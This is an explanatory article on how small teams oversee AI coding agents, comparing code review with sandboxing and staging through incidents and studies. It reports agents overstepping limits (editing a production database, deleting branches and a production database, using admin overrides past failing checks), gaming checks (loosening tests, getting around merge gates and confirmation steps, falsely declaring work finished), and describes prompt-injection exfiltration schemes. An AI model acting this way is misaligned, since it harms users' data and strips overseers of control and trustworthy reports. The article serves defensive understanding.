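# Human oversight of AI-generated code in small teams: review discipline and environment isolation

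## Where can an AI coding agent do harm, and where can a person step in?

A coding agent is an AI model that takes a software request in ordinary language, then edits files and runs commands by itself to make the change and test it. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Developers who use these agents disagree about what keeps them safe. Some rely on reading every change before it reaches users. Others want to limit what the agent can access while it works, or to try the change first on a separate copy of the product. Each measure applies at a particular point in the work, so they are easiest to compare by following one small task from start to finish.

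Suppose a developer runs a booking site for a few small hotels, and guests use it every day. Developers call the running site and its database of bookings "production", meaning the system and data that real users depend on. The developer opens a coding agent on a laptop and types a one-line request to add a discount-code field to the checkout page.

### From the request to the diff

UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, lecture material from autumn 2026, divides a coding agent's work among three layers. The model chooses the next step. The harness, a program around the model, checks whether the settings allow that step and, if so, passes it to the operating system, which carries it out with the developer's ordinary permissions. The output goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives an answer instead of asking for another tool. One typed sentence can therefore start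 many commands. In the lecture's example, a request to fix how a program handles empty searches starts six.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the developer could run from the same terminal. If the developer can log in to the production database from that terminal, so can the agent.

The agent first reads the checkout page, the price calculation and the configuration files. One of those files may contain a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives access to another system. Reading the production database password does no damage by itself, but the agent can now use it.

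Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a file, web page or message to trick an agent into following their instructions. For example, while looking up how other sites handle coupons, the agent might open a page containing a hidden instruction to send the configuration file to a stranger's server. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that developers may never be able to rule out such attacks completely, because a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

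The safeguard here is an agent sandbox, which limits the files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces those limits regardless of the model's output. OpenAI lets Codex users make local secrets unreadable to the agent while it can still edit everything else. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex removes configured secrets before the agent starts work and keeps the network off unless the developer turns it on. An agent that followed the planted line would then have no password to send and no connection to send it over.

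Next the agent runs commands. It might install a package, start a copy of the site on the laptop, and check how the database stores booking prices. The discount needs a new column in the bookings table. If the agent has the production password, it might alter the live table, or mistake it for a practice copy and wipe it.

A permission prompt, which requires the developer's yes or no before the agent runs a command or edits a file, can stop this. It works only if the developer reads and understands the command, and people who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent sandbox can stop the same command without anyone's attention, provided the production database lies outside the sandbox's boundary. According to Anthropic, permission settings determine whether a command runs, and isolation restricts what it can access once it does.

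How often Claude Code asks a developer for approval depends on the settings. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a manual mode, which asks before most edits and commands, and a mode that allows file edits but still asks about most other commands. In planning mode, the agent proposes changes without making them. But current versions start interactive sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor in "auto" mode, where a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky, so the developer no longer checks each command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

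The agent then writes the code for the new field and the arithmetic behind it, and either can be wrong in many ways. The site might accept expired discount codes, or let a guest apply the same code repeatedly until the price falls below zero. Mistakes are easy to undo at this stage because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the developer can rewind to that copy.

Tests are the first safeguard against them. A test is a short program that checks whether the code behaves as it should, and the agent usually runs the tests itself. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Osmani (2026) warns that an agent may change how the software behaves and then "fix" the test so that it passes. If the booking site's new code fails a test that no total may be negative, the agent can loosen the test until the code passes. Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes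 to the code.

Running tests also means running commands. Many test suites empty their database before they start. If the configuration on this laptop points at production, a routine test run deletes every booking.

Finally the agent presents a diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds to the code and removes from it. The diff often arrives as a pull request, a proposed change held for inspection before someone merges it into the main version of the code. The developer can now read what the agent wrote, perhaps with help from an AI reviewer, a model that comments on the change alongside or instead of a human reader. Review discipline is the habit of merging or deploying only changes one has checked and understood. A careful reader could spot the missing expiry check and the loosened test here. UT Austin's lecturers stress that agreeing to the agent's plan earlier does not count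 as this check. Deciding whether the plan is sensible is separate from deciding whether the change carries it out, and people tend to skip the second decision.

### From the merge to the guests

After a change is merged, deployment puts the new version into production. Many teams automate this process. The glossary of OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, describes pipelines that build and test each change and then deliver it automatically to an "acceptance environment". This is a test environment, also called staging or preview, where developers try a change on a running copy of the product, separate from production, before deployment.

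On such a copy, the developer can book a room as a guest would, enter the discount code twice, and check the total. Trying the page may reveal problems that reading the diff did not, such as a discount box that covers the payment button on a small phone. The copy needs its own database and payment account, because if it shares them with production, test bookings will take real rooms and charge real cards.

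If the fault still gets through, guests find it. The developer can roll back, meaning return the site to its previous version, and OpenAI advises Codex users to save their work in small, frequent steps to make this easy. Rolling back stops further losses but doesn't correct the price for the forty guests who already booked, because their bookings are data, which the old code will still display. For lost or corrupted data the developer needs a backup, a copy from some earlier time, and restoring it loses whatever guests have done since. A backup gives little protection if the agent's credentials can also delete it.

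### Harm through the code and harm through actions

Accidents along this path fall into two groups. Harm through the code happens when someone merges a faulty change and the product runs it. Harm through actions happens when an agent's own commands cause damage while it works, whether or not anyone merges any code.

Reviewing a diff can catch only harm done through the code, as the new database column shows. Suppose the agent writes the instruction that alters the bookings table into a file in the pull request. The developer can read it, notice that it drops the old price column, and refuse the change. If the agent instead runs the same instruction directly on the production database, the column is gone at once. The diff arrives twenty minutes later, too late for even a careful review to prevent the loss, and it may look flawless because it records changes to the code, not the database.

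Claude Code can undo its edits to files, but not its actions on databases, outside services and deployments, which Anthropic says "can't be checkpointed".

Agents also cause harm through actions that never appear in a diff, including at the companies that build them. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes a case in which agents deleted branches, parallel versions of the code, from a shared server. The company has also described actions that its classifier blocked. In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. Anthropic chose these cases to promote the classifier, so they are weak evidence of how often such actions occur.

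Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026 and covers much besides software, and a model classified each action in isolation. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful, and the company's example is sending an email to a customer. Still, at that rate, an agent that runs hundreds of commands a day would soon take an irreversible action.

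Isolation has the opposite weakness, because it does not catch mistakes in the code the agent writes. An agent that works on a project must be able to change its files, and Anthropic warns that a sandbox which allows this leaves the code open to modification. The agent that let guests stack discount codes only edited files it was supposed to edit. Even the strictest sandbox would not stop that mistake from reaching production, where the code runs with access to bookings and payments.

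How much these harms matter depends on the blast radius, which is how much one wrong step can damage. Osmani describes a range from nothing at all to angry users, with money and personal data at stake. When harm comes through the code, the blast radius depends on who uses the feature and what the feature touches. A bad discount, for example, costs the hotels some revenue. When harm comes through the agent's actions, the blast radius depends on the agent's surroundings. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code an agent generates can get at whatever files, credentials and network its environment offers. If a developer leaves the production password within reach, an agent asked to work on a text field could damage every booking.

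### Two things called a "sandbox"

Developers use the word "sandbox" for both the boundary around the agent and the separate copy of the product, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. The agent sandbox restricts the agent's commands while it works, but doesn't show whether the discount is calculated correctly. People can check that in the test environment after the agent has written the code, but the test environment doesn't limit what the agent could reach while writing it.

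A project can have a staging site or an isolated agent without having the other. A developer may keep an excellent staging site but run the agent on a laptop full of production credentials, where it can still damage the production database. Another may confine the agent to a virtual machine but deploy its code to users without testing it first. The claim that a small project needs no sandbox because its owner reads every change may therefore be fairly sensible if "sandbox" means a staging site, but it is wrong if the word means a boundary around the agent. Careful reading can catch some of the problems a staging site would, but it can't replace the boundary because it happens after the agent has acted.

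A single virtual machine can both confine the agent and give the developer a place to try the result, if it holds a working copy of the site with invented bookings and no production credentials. It is still worth checking separately whether the machine confines the agent and whether the copy resembles production closely enough to reveal faults.

### How developers use agents at the end of 2026

In the discount-code story, a developer is sitting at the laptop, but coding agents increasingly run with nobody there. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer without a screen that starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight projects. Claude Code fixes failed builds, updates dependencies, writes features he requested the night before, and opens pull requests, which he reviews and merges. Corwin (2026), in *From one Claude Code session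 to a team of agents*, used to spend an hour a night trying to add one feature to a hobby game. He now has agents working around the clock on several computers, merges about eight pull requests a day, and spends the hour playing the game to see whether it is fun.

These two are ahead of most people. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage for OpenAI, found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week in June. About 64% of individual users never ran two at once. Inside OpenAI, the median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on the day measured, while the heaviest 1% accumulated around 71 hours of agent time in a day, which requires running several agents in parallel. The tasks are getting bigger too. *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) reported that 25.6% of sampled individual users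 had handed over at least one job that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

When an agent runs unattended for a long time, such as overnight, nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so whatever protects production from its commands has to work automatically. A person can next step in at the pull request, where more code will be waiting for review. Osmani remarks that an agent can produce a thousand lines of code in less time than he needs to read a paragraph.

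## Why do some developers say the problem is self-discipline?

Developers who put safety down to self-discipline know that agents write code faster than anyone can read it. Their answer is that nobody has to merge it. No single author sets out the whole argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. Code that an agent writes reaches users only if a person merges it, or has let the agent merge it.
2. Every developer already has the means of checking it: the diff, the tests, a way to run the program and a way to revert the change.
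3. Someone who looked would have noticed most of the bad changes that shipped.
4. No sandbox can tell good code from bad.

Some developers think teams lack the habit of reviewing code, and that new infrastructure will not create it. Because their argument is about review, it applies to harm that comes through the code.

### Who makes the argument

In *Living Dangerously with Claude*, an October 2025 thread on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News, the software developer Thomas Ptacek compared an agent's work to a pull request from an anonymous contributor to an open-source project. His rule for both was "if you're not sure what the code does, you don't merge it". That June, in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, he had written that developers have always been responsible for what they merge. He reads the model's code line by line and edits nearly all of it before merging. He thinks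 developers who can't get through the dull, repetitive code a model writes lack skill.

Contieri is stricter in *AI Coding Tip 006*. He tells developers not to commit code they can't explain. His twelve steps, from asking for the code to committing it, include reading every line and trying the code locally with realistic cases. He allows no exception for "simple" refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. One reader called this the most important rule in AI coding and the one everyone skips, then asked how anybody follows it when the agent produces more than 200 lines.

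Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, thinks developers have given up discipline for volume. A person writing bad code by hand can add only so many mistakes in a day, and eventually cleans up the mess when it hurts enough. A group of agents has no such limit, so small errors pile up until the developer trusts neither the code nor the tests, which the agents also wrote. Zechner thinks two people with agents can make a codebase as tangled in weeks as a large company would in years. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He recommends that developers limit the code agents write each day to what the developers can review, and write the architecture by hand. Simon Willison, the developer whose talk prompted the Hacker News thread, agreed with the diagnosis but was not convinced that writing by hand is the best remedy (Willison, 2026).

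Duncan, a solo founder building a marketing system, makes a more modest claim. He lets agents work directly in his development environment, publish posts and deploy, and he reviews afterwards. His agents also read GitHub issues, whose wording sometimes conflicts with their instructions. He accepts that risk and catches the problems in review, which he calls inelegant but workable at his scale. But he is the only user, no production traffic depends on the system, and he loses only time when something fails. He has already lost some this way. After spending hours getting a feature to work, he asked an agent to tidy the branch the next day, and it broke the application. He expects to need proper safety systems if the project grows. His case supports working without them when there is little to lose, but not the stronger claim that discipline can replace them.

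### What the discipline consists of

Developers who recommend discipline mostly describe a procedure rather than a character trait. It begins with giving the agent a small task. In ScrappyStack's *The review tax*, a developer reports that a forty-line diff across four files is about the most he can review rigorously in one sitting. He therefore asks for a change to one file, reviews and commits it, and only then asks for the next. On the booking site, that might mean asking for the rule that validates discount codes before asking for the box on the checkout page.

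Next the developer writes down what the change must do: a guest can use each code once, expired codes fail, and no total drops below zero. The UT Austin lecturers advise choosing at this stage what evidence will decide whether to accept the change, before the developer can be swayed by a diff they like. Here the evidence could be a booking in which a guest tries the same code a second time and it fails.

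When the diff arrives, the developer runs automatic checks first. The tutorial site Real Python recommends tools that catch mechanical faults, such as a password left in the code or a call to a function that doesn't exist. Next, the developer reads the changes to the tests, in case the agent has loosened one, and then the code itself, starting with the riskiest parts. Real Python starts with security and the handling of user input and data, so the developer reads the lines that decide who gets a discount well before the styling of the box.

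Then the developer runs the result and tries the discount twice, as a guest would. If they can't explain the change afterwards, Contieri's rule forbids committing it, and if they are unsure what it does, Ptacek's forbids merging it. Tiredness is also a reason to stop. According to Real Python, most people start to lose focus after about four hundred lines or an hour of work, so a change that arrives late in the evening can wait until morning.

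### Where the argument holds and where it breaks

The merge is a dependable safeguard only if the agent can't approve it. Anthropic reports that its internal agent now merges more than half of the company's code but that engineers own the final approval, so a person still decides whether code reaches users. On a one-person project, that human decision can disappear by accident.

Christopher Meiklejohn builds Zabriskie, a social app for live music, alone with several AI agents, and keeps a log of what goes wrong. In April 2026 he told Claude Code that a concert had started but the app wasn't showing it as live. The agent fetched the connection details for the production database and changed the concert's record directly (Meiklejohn, 2026, *The Feature That Has Never Worked*). He had told it several times to make all database changes through migrations, which are scripts kept with the code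 for reviewers to read. The edit did little damage, but it removed the only chance that evening to see whether the repaired code worked. Careful review before merging could not have stopped the edit, because the agent made it directly in the database.

In other apparent emergencies, the agent pushed code straight to the main branch, merged before the tests had finished, and used an administrator's override to get past failing checks. A defender of the self-discipline view could fairly say that Meiklejohn "let" the agent merge by giving it that power. But the remedy would then be to take the power away, which reading the code more carefully would not do.

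Every developer has the tools for checking code, but time and skill are harder to come by. MacIver (2026) had Claude write macros in the programming language Rust, which he admits he is bad at. He worked out how the code could fail, made sure tests covered those cases, and was happy with the result without fully understanding it. Contieri's standard would not allow him to commit it. MacIver's substitute for full understanding is to review the tests at least as thoroughly as the code and to require that they exercise every line. This is a sensible way to handle a gap in skill, but Osmani points out that such coverage only shows that a line ran, not that the test would fail if the line were wrong.

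As for time, the cryptographer Matthew Green objected in the Hacker News thread that Willison had produced 14,000 lines in several days. Reviewing that much would take 35 sittings at Real Python's 400 lines a sitting. Willison replied that almost none of the code could do harm if he didn't review it. One project ran in a container that he threw away, another ran inside the browser's protections, and he did review the code that would run on a machine he cared about. By August 2026 he was writing that eyeballing every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. His version of discipline is selective, and it needs good judgment about which code could do serious harm.

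A review habit, selective or not, can fail when there is too much code to review. Osmani cites measurements by Faros AI covering 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, merges without any review rose by 31.3%, although nobody had decided to stop reviewing. Teams with mature engineering practices fared as badly as the rest, which counts against the view that developers only lack the habit, since these teams had it and didn't keep it up. However, Faros sells software analytics, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and a solo developer can slow the agent down in a way that an employee under pressure to deliver perhaps can't.

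Whether someone who looked would have noticed most bad changes is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what counts as looking. Meiklejohn's log includes changes that a look would have caught and others that it would not. In one case, his agent redesigned the app's festival pages, and all 543 tests passed. He merged the change, opened the site, and found a solid black rectangle at the top and cards that did nothing when he tapped them. Meiklejohn observed in *Babysitting the Agent* (2026) that anyone who had tapped the page once would have seen the problem.

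Other faults were much harder to spot. The job meant to mark concerts as live skipped them all without an error message, because the production system lacked a set of time-zone files. A script that removed duplicate festival shows also deleted users' attendance records wherever a band had played twice in one day. Someone reviewing the script would have had to think of that case, and Glyph notes in *What Is Code Review For?* that people can't reliably find bugs they aren't looking for.

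Deliberate concealment is even harder to catch in review. Green worried that an agent misled by prompt injection could hide a stolen password in the code it writes, perhaps in invisible characters. In a simple example from Willison, a planted instruction tells the agent to encode the machine's environment settings, which often include passwords, and put them in a hidden comment on the site's terms-and-conditions page. The attacker reads the page once the site is live. Ptacek had been arguing that developers successfully review such pull requests all the time, but he conceded that this one sounded "legit" and said he had misread Green. Making sure the agent never sees the password does help, but cutting off its network access would not, because the published site would still expose the password.

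An agent sandbox can't recognise bad code, just as reading a diff can't undo a command that has already run. But other kinds of infrastructure can recognise some bad code. Real Python's scanners, for example, flag a secret key left in a file whether or not anybody reads the file, though they miss most logic errors. The limits of sandboxes therefore don't show that infrastructure can't do part of a reviewer's work.

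### Is handing over a password a lapse of discipline?

Defenders reply that when an agent's actions cause harm, someone gave it the means. The dispute intensified in April 2026, when an agent running in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that handles reservations for car rental firms. In *AI didn't delete your database, you did*, Diallo complained that the founder's account of the incident lacked any accountability, and asked why an interface that could delete the whole database existed at all. In the Hacker News debate on Diallo's post, one developer wrote, "I am the one giving the tool access." He sets up his own tools so that the model must wait for his approval. In another Hacker News exchange, a developer said that expertise had taught him never to give a model write access to a production database.

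This is good advice, and Ptacek follows it too. His June 2025 essay mentions in passing that no language model has any access to production where he works. But keeping production credentials away from an agent is isolation, even when the motive is self-discipline. If discipline includes this, it is no longer an alternative to isolation, and its supporters can no longer claim that reading the code is enough. In *Agentic coding techniques*, Lee asks for both a person who understands and reviews the code before merging it and an agent that can't reach data outside its task.

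The reply also assumes that developers know what they have handed over. According to Notebookcheck, the agent at PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also authorised deletions. The founder, quoted in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), said the company would never have stored the token had it known this. Perhaps it should have checked, but a rule against giving an agent dangerous credentials only protects against those that developers recognise as dangerous, while a boundary that allows only what the task needs doesn't depend on them recognising every one.

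The founder answered the charge of carelessness in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* by comparing himself to a driver whose car turns out to lack the airbags he paid for. Both sides are arguing mainly about blame, and deciding who was at fault would not show how to prevent the next deletion. Diallo's own experience is more useful here. In 2010 he accidentally deleted the main copy of his company's code while deploying by hand. He took responsibility, but the fix was still a change to the infrastructure. After restoring the code, the lead developer had him write a script to automate deployment so that the mistake couldn't happen again.

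Several of his critics on Hacker News made similar arguments. One cited poka-yoke, a Japanese manufacturing term for designing a process so that the wrong step is hard to take. Another cited the hierarchy of controls from workplace safety, which ranks removing or isolating a hazard above changing how people work.

### Does an automatic check count as discipline or infrastructure?

Some developers use the word "discipline" to mean setting up technical safeguards. One Hacker News commenter, who has run Claude Code without permission prompts for a year, says safety is the developer's responsibility and that a responsible developer should provide version control, file systems the agent can't alter, and read-only access tokens.

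Charity Majors, whose company Honeycomb makes tools for developers, gives the fullest version of this argument. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors (2026) compares the arrival of coding agents with an earlier change in how companies ran servers. Administrators used to repair each server by hand, and over the years every machine ended up in a state that nobody fully understood. With "immutable infrastructure", they stopped repairing machines and replaced them with new ones built from a written recipe. Honeycomb still automatically destroys one of its older servers every Tuesday, which is why its engineers trust that they can rebuild it. Majors expects developers to treat code the same way. If a team records what its software must do in tests and in measurements from production, it can throw the code away and regenerate it. She adds that the tools for this don't exist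 yet.

The discipline in Majors's title therefore differs greatly from Contieri's. She treats short, fast feedback loops as its main sign and guesses that fewer than one team in ten has them. She denies telling anyone to drop code review, but she thinks people are bad at validation because they forget too much and get used to repetition too quickly, and she calls them its weakest link. In the essay that led to this one, she suggested that colleagues who disagree about unread code should ask what would make them comfortable shipping it, then build that.

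According to Honeycomb's *AI amplifies existing practices*, the company deploys every hour, shipping about seventy pull requests on a typical workday and reverting one to three. A bad change reaches everyone, but for less than an hour, and engineers can switch off a single feature without redeploying. These practices limit harm from the deployed code, but not from an AI agent's actions. Majors says she is writing for strong, established teams and not for tiny startups without customers, so a solo developer can adopt the idea more easily than the tooling.

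Meiklejohn has tried something like it on his own. He required every pull request to include a "permit", a file stating the scope and risk of the change and pointing to evidence that it worked. Agents skipped, broke or got around the permit nine times. He first responded by wording the agents' instructions more firmly and adding a script that blocked offending changes, but the script ran only on machines where someone had chosen to install it. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026), Meiklejohn compares this to posting a height-limit sign at a parking garage instead of installing a steel bar that would stop a truck. He had approved each of these fixes in review himself, and he concedes that they had no chance of working.

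His steel bar suggests a way to tell infrastructure from habit. A rule is infrastructure if it runs even when the developer is tired or the agent ignores it; otherwise it is still a habit, even if someone has written it as a script. By that test, infrastructure includes a compulsory check on the code that blocks a merge when tests fail, and a hook on the agent's commands that blocks direct writes to the database. Such a hook is narrower than a sandbox, and agents can find ways past narrow rules. One developer in the debate over Diallo's post had added a confirmation step to his deployments, and within about three weeks his agent had automated its way around it.

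Building the check well still takes discipline. In *Building in Public*, the developer never lets the agent merge and requires automated tests to pass, but he first made sure that those tests weren't failing silently. Meiklejohn learned why that matters when his permit gate, finally working, passed a change that had all its paperwork in order but left every page of the app blank during a concert. The tests had checked only the loading screen. Going back through the gate would have taken ten minutes, too long during the concert, so he restored the old version directly through his hosting service. Constraints can find only the problems somebody thought to look for, yet Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Quality* that once the stakes rise, they must check whatever the developer doesn't read.

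By early May, Meiklejohn had added 52 automatic checks in fourteen days, each after a specific incident. One blocks code from being sent off if it is behind the main version, and another rejects fixed colours that would break the app's dark mode. He logged 22 incidents in the first of those weeks and 34 in the second. The rise is poor evidence against the checks, since the agents may have done more work, and he reports that each check stops the mistake it was written for. But in both weeks, about half the incidents involved an agent declaring something finished when he found that it wasn't. He writes that the checks spare him from repeating any particular rule, but he still has to open every finished feature and click through it himself.

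## How much do people catch when they read agent-written changes?

The stricter advocates of self-discipline would also have Meiklejohn read every diff. How much that protects his users depends on whether he has time to read them all and how many of the faults he notices. Even then, review only protects against harm that comes through the code.

### How long does the reading take?

In the 1970s, long before agents wrote code, Michael Fagan of IBM had small groups inspect a program together before anyone tested it. Most teams have since adopted a lighter process. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) describes modern reviews as brief discussions with few reviewers and rapid approval, and notes that even code written by people often gets little substantive criticism.

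*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), a survey, found that the median respondent would accept up to 800 lines in one review. According to the paper, that is roughly ten times what guidelines and developer folklore recommend. It is also twice the 400 lines after which, according to Real Python, most people start to lose focus.

Reading an agent's changes can take most of a working day. Suppose an agent changes 2,000 lines in a day and the developer reads 300 lines an hour, a pace assumed for illustration. The reading takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Someone who reads twice as fast still needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, and neither figure includes running the program or rereading the parts the agent had to correct. Two thousand lines a day is not extreme, since Willison's 14,000 lines in "several days" average the same if "several" means seven.

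*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the average change merged by a person at Meta grew by 105.9% in lines of code over a year, while the volume of changes per developer rose by 51%. If "volume" means the number of changes, each developer now sends out about three times as many lines as a year earlier. Coding agents account for more than 80% of the growth. Over the same period, the share of changes that got a timely review fell, and Meta responded by letting an automated system approve and merge changes that the system rates as low-risk.

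### Does anyone look?

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in fairly popular public projects on GitHub. People visibly took part in reviewing 5,350 of them, or 15.9%. Only AI reviewers commented on another 7,625, and the remaining 20,621 have no recorded review.

The same projects seem to treat code written by people similarly, so this may not be neglect of agents' code in particular. Duma and colleagues compared the two in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

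| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | AI reviewers only | People only | People and AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| By agents, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 5.7% | 24.4% |
| By people, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 16.5% | 14.3% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of all agent-written pull requests, reviewed or not, and 30.8% of human-written ones. Most pull requests in these projects show no sign of a human reader, whoever wrote them, so weak review seems to be more an existing habit than one caused by agents.

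The record also misses some reading, because a maintainer who studies a whole diff, finds nothing wrong and merges it without comment leaves the same trace as one who never opened it. Duma and colleagues warn against treating their counts as proof that oversight has declined. Their counts also include unmerged pull requests, which do no harm if nobody reads them.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked only merged pull requests. In mid-2025, developers merged more than half of agents' pull requests with no human review. By early 2026 that share had dropped to about 14%, which is also the steady rate for code written by people. This is the most encouraging result for the self-discipline view, because it suggests that developers can learn within months to review agents' code as often as people's, without being forced to.

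That finding has a large qualification, though. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets independent review more often than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if they count as the author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues present this as an example of how easily such results reverse. They also point out that Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend over time, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less as they got used to agents.

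Both classifications are partly right. The developer didn't type the code, so they can read it with fresh eyes. But they chose what to request, and they probably watched the agent work and want the feature. If they forgot when writing the request that discount codes expire, they may well forget it again when reading the result.

Some evidence also suggests that review has become more casual for reasons that have little to do with agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. The first group's testing improved slightly after agents arrived, and their pull request descriptions grew by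 76.8%, although a longer description is weak evidence of care when an agent can write it. The comparison group may also have used some AI, since pasting in code from a chatbot leaves no record of agent activity.

### What do reviewers do with an agent's change?

A recorded review can be anything from a close reading to a thumbs-up. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at the content of reviews, studying 278,790 conversations that reviewers attached to specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. In 6,519 of these, a person reviewed an agent's code. Conversations about human code averaged 1.76 comments, and those about agents' code were 11.8% longer.

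The extra length of these exchanges doesn't necessarily mean extra scrutiny. In the example Zhong and colleagues give, a reviewer asks an agent to move part of its change into a separate pull request. The agent offers to do so, then explains that it cannot create pull requests. The reviewer spends the sixteen-turn exchange finding out what the agent can do.

When people reviewed human code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related change in the merged code without any exchange with an AI, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. This gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because two thirds of the conversations with agents went on to include such an exchange, and some of those produced a change later, though the rate fell as the exchanges continued. Rejecting a pull request outright also counts as no change, even if it kept a serious fault from reaching users. Still, a reviewer's remark to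 a colleague seems more likely to improve the code than the same remark to an agent.

Reviewers also ask agents fewer questions. Requests to explain the purpose or design of a change make up 31% of people's opening comments on human code and 17% of those on agents' code. Reviewers more often tell the agent what to do without saying what is wrong. Duma and colleagues found the same thing in their sample, where 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Without those instructions and the automated commands, agents' pull requests drew about 0.43 human comments each and human pull requests about 0.74. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "looks good to me".

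An instruction to fix something can come from careful reading. But when developers stop asking questions, they also stop getting explanations, and Contieri's rule against committing code one can't explain depends on those. If a developer tells the agent to "handle expired codes" and sees the test pass, the fault is fixed, but they may be no better prepared to judge the next change to the same file.

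### What happens when more code arrives?

The largest study of agents inside companies is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. The records cover code on GitHub, tasks tracked in Jira and engineers' calendars. Because firms adopted coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare how firms changed after adoption with how firms that had not yet adopted agents changed. This comparison is valid only if early and late adopters would have developed in much the same way without agents. They argue that this is plausible because legal approval and security checks delay adoption at some firms for reasons unrelated to their growth.

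Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new results, which cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers produced 44% more lines of code and 35.7% more pull requests. They also finished 13.7% more tasks, an estimate Chen and Stratton call borderline. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to gain approval. They waited longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself then took 58.5% longer and drew 38.6% more comments per change.

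Dividing the increase in code by the increase in pull requests suggests that the average pull request grew by only about 6%, so reviewers spent much longer on changes of nearly the same size. Some of that time was probably spent waiting for corrections, which records of when a review began and ended don't distinguish from reading. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on earlier results from the study, reported that requests for revisions had almost doubled.

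The estimates have changed as the data grew. In the August version, firms with agents wrote 30% more code but showed no significant rise in finished tasks, and Chen and Stratton thought they could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Three months later, their best estimate of the rise was above 12%. The delay in review has persisted across versions, but the claim that agents bring no additional finished work now looks too strong.

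Factors other than review could also help explain why so much extra code yields so little extra product. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version, suggested that design decisions or testing might be holding teams up, that engineers might be using the time they save to tidy old code, that cautious firms might be giving agents only unimportant work, or that the tasks themselves might be changing. Chen and Stratton tested one form of the last idea by training a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had become longer. Their findings on waiting times and revisions make review a convincing part of the explanation, but don't rule out the others.

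Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They found that the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing it. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more AI effort does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. In four app marketplaces, they saw moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

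Companies that sell developer analytics report a larger imbalance. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 Faros AI study of more than 10,000 developers. The study found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, that the average pull request was 154% larger, and that review time rose by 91%. Bug counts rose by 9%. Osmani quotes figures from GitClear, another analytics company, showing about four times as much code for perhaps a tenth more delivered value. GitClear's Bill Harding concedes that part of that gain may exist because stronger developers were more likely to use AI heavily.

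Faros measured longer review times and, later, a 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges. The two findings are compatible because average review time covers only the changes that someone reviewed. In the same team, reviewers can spend longer on the changes they get to while colleagues merge some of the rest without waiting.

The firms Chen and Stratton studied absorbed the load by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Labour spent on writing fell by an estimated 22.7%, and labour spent on review rose by an estimated 43.4%. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) instead told its developers to double their output and judged success by the number of pull requests they merged. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many pull requests. AI and other automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.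 The company reached its target after ten months.

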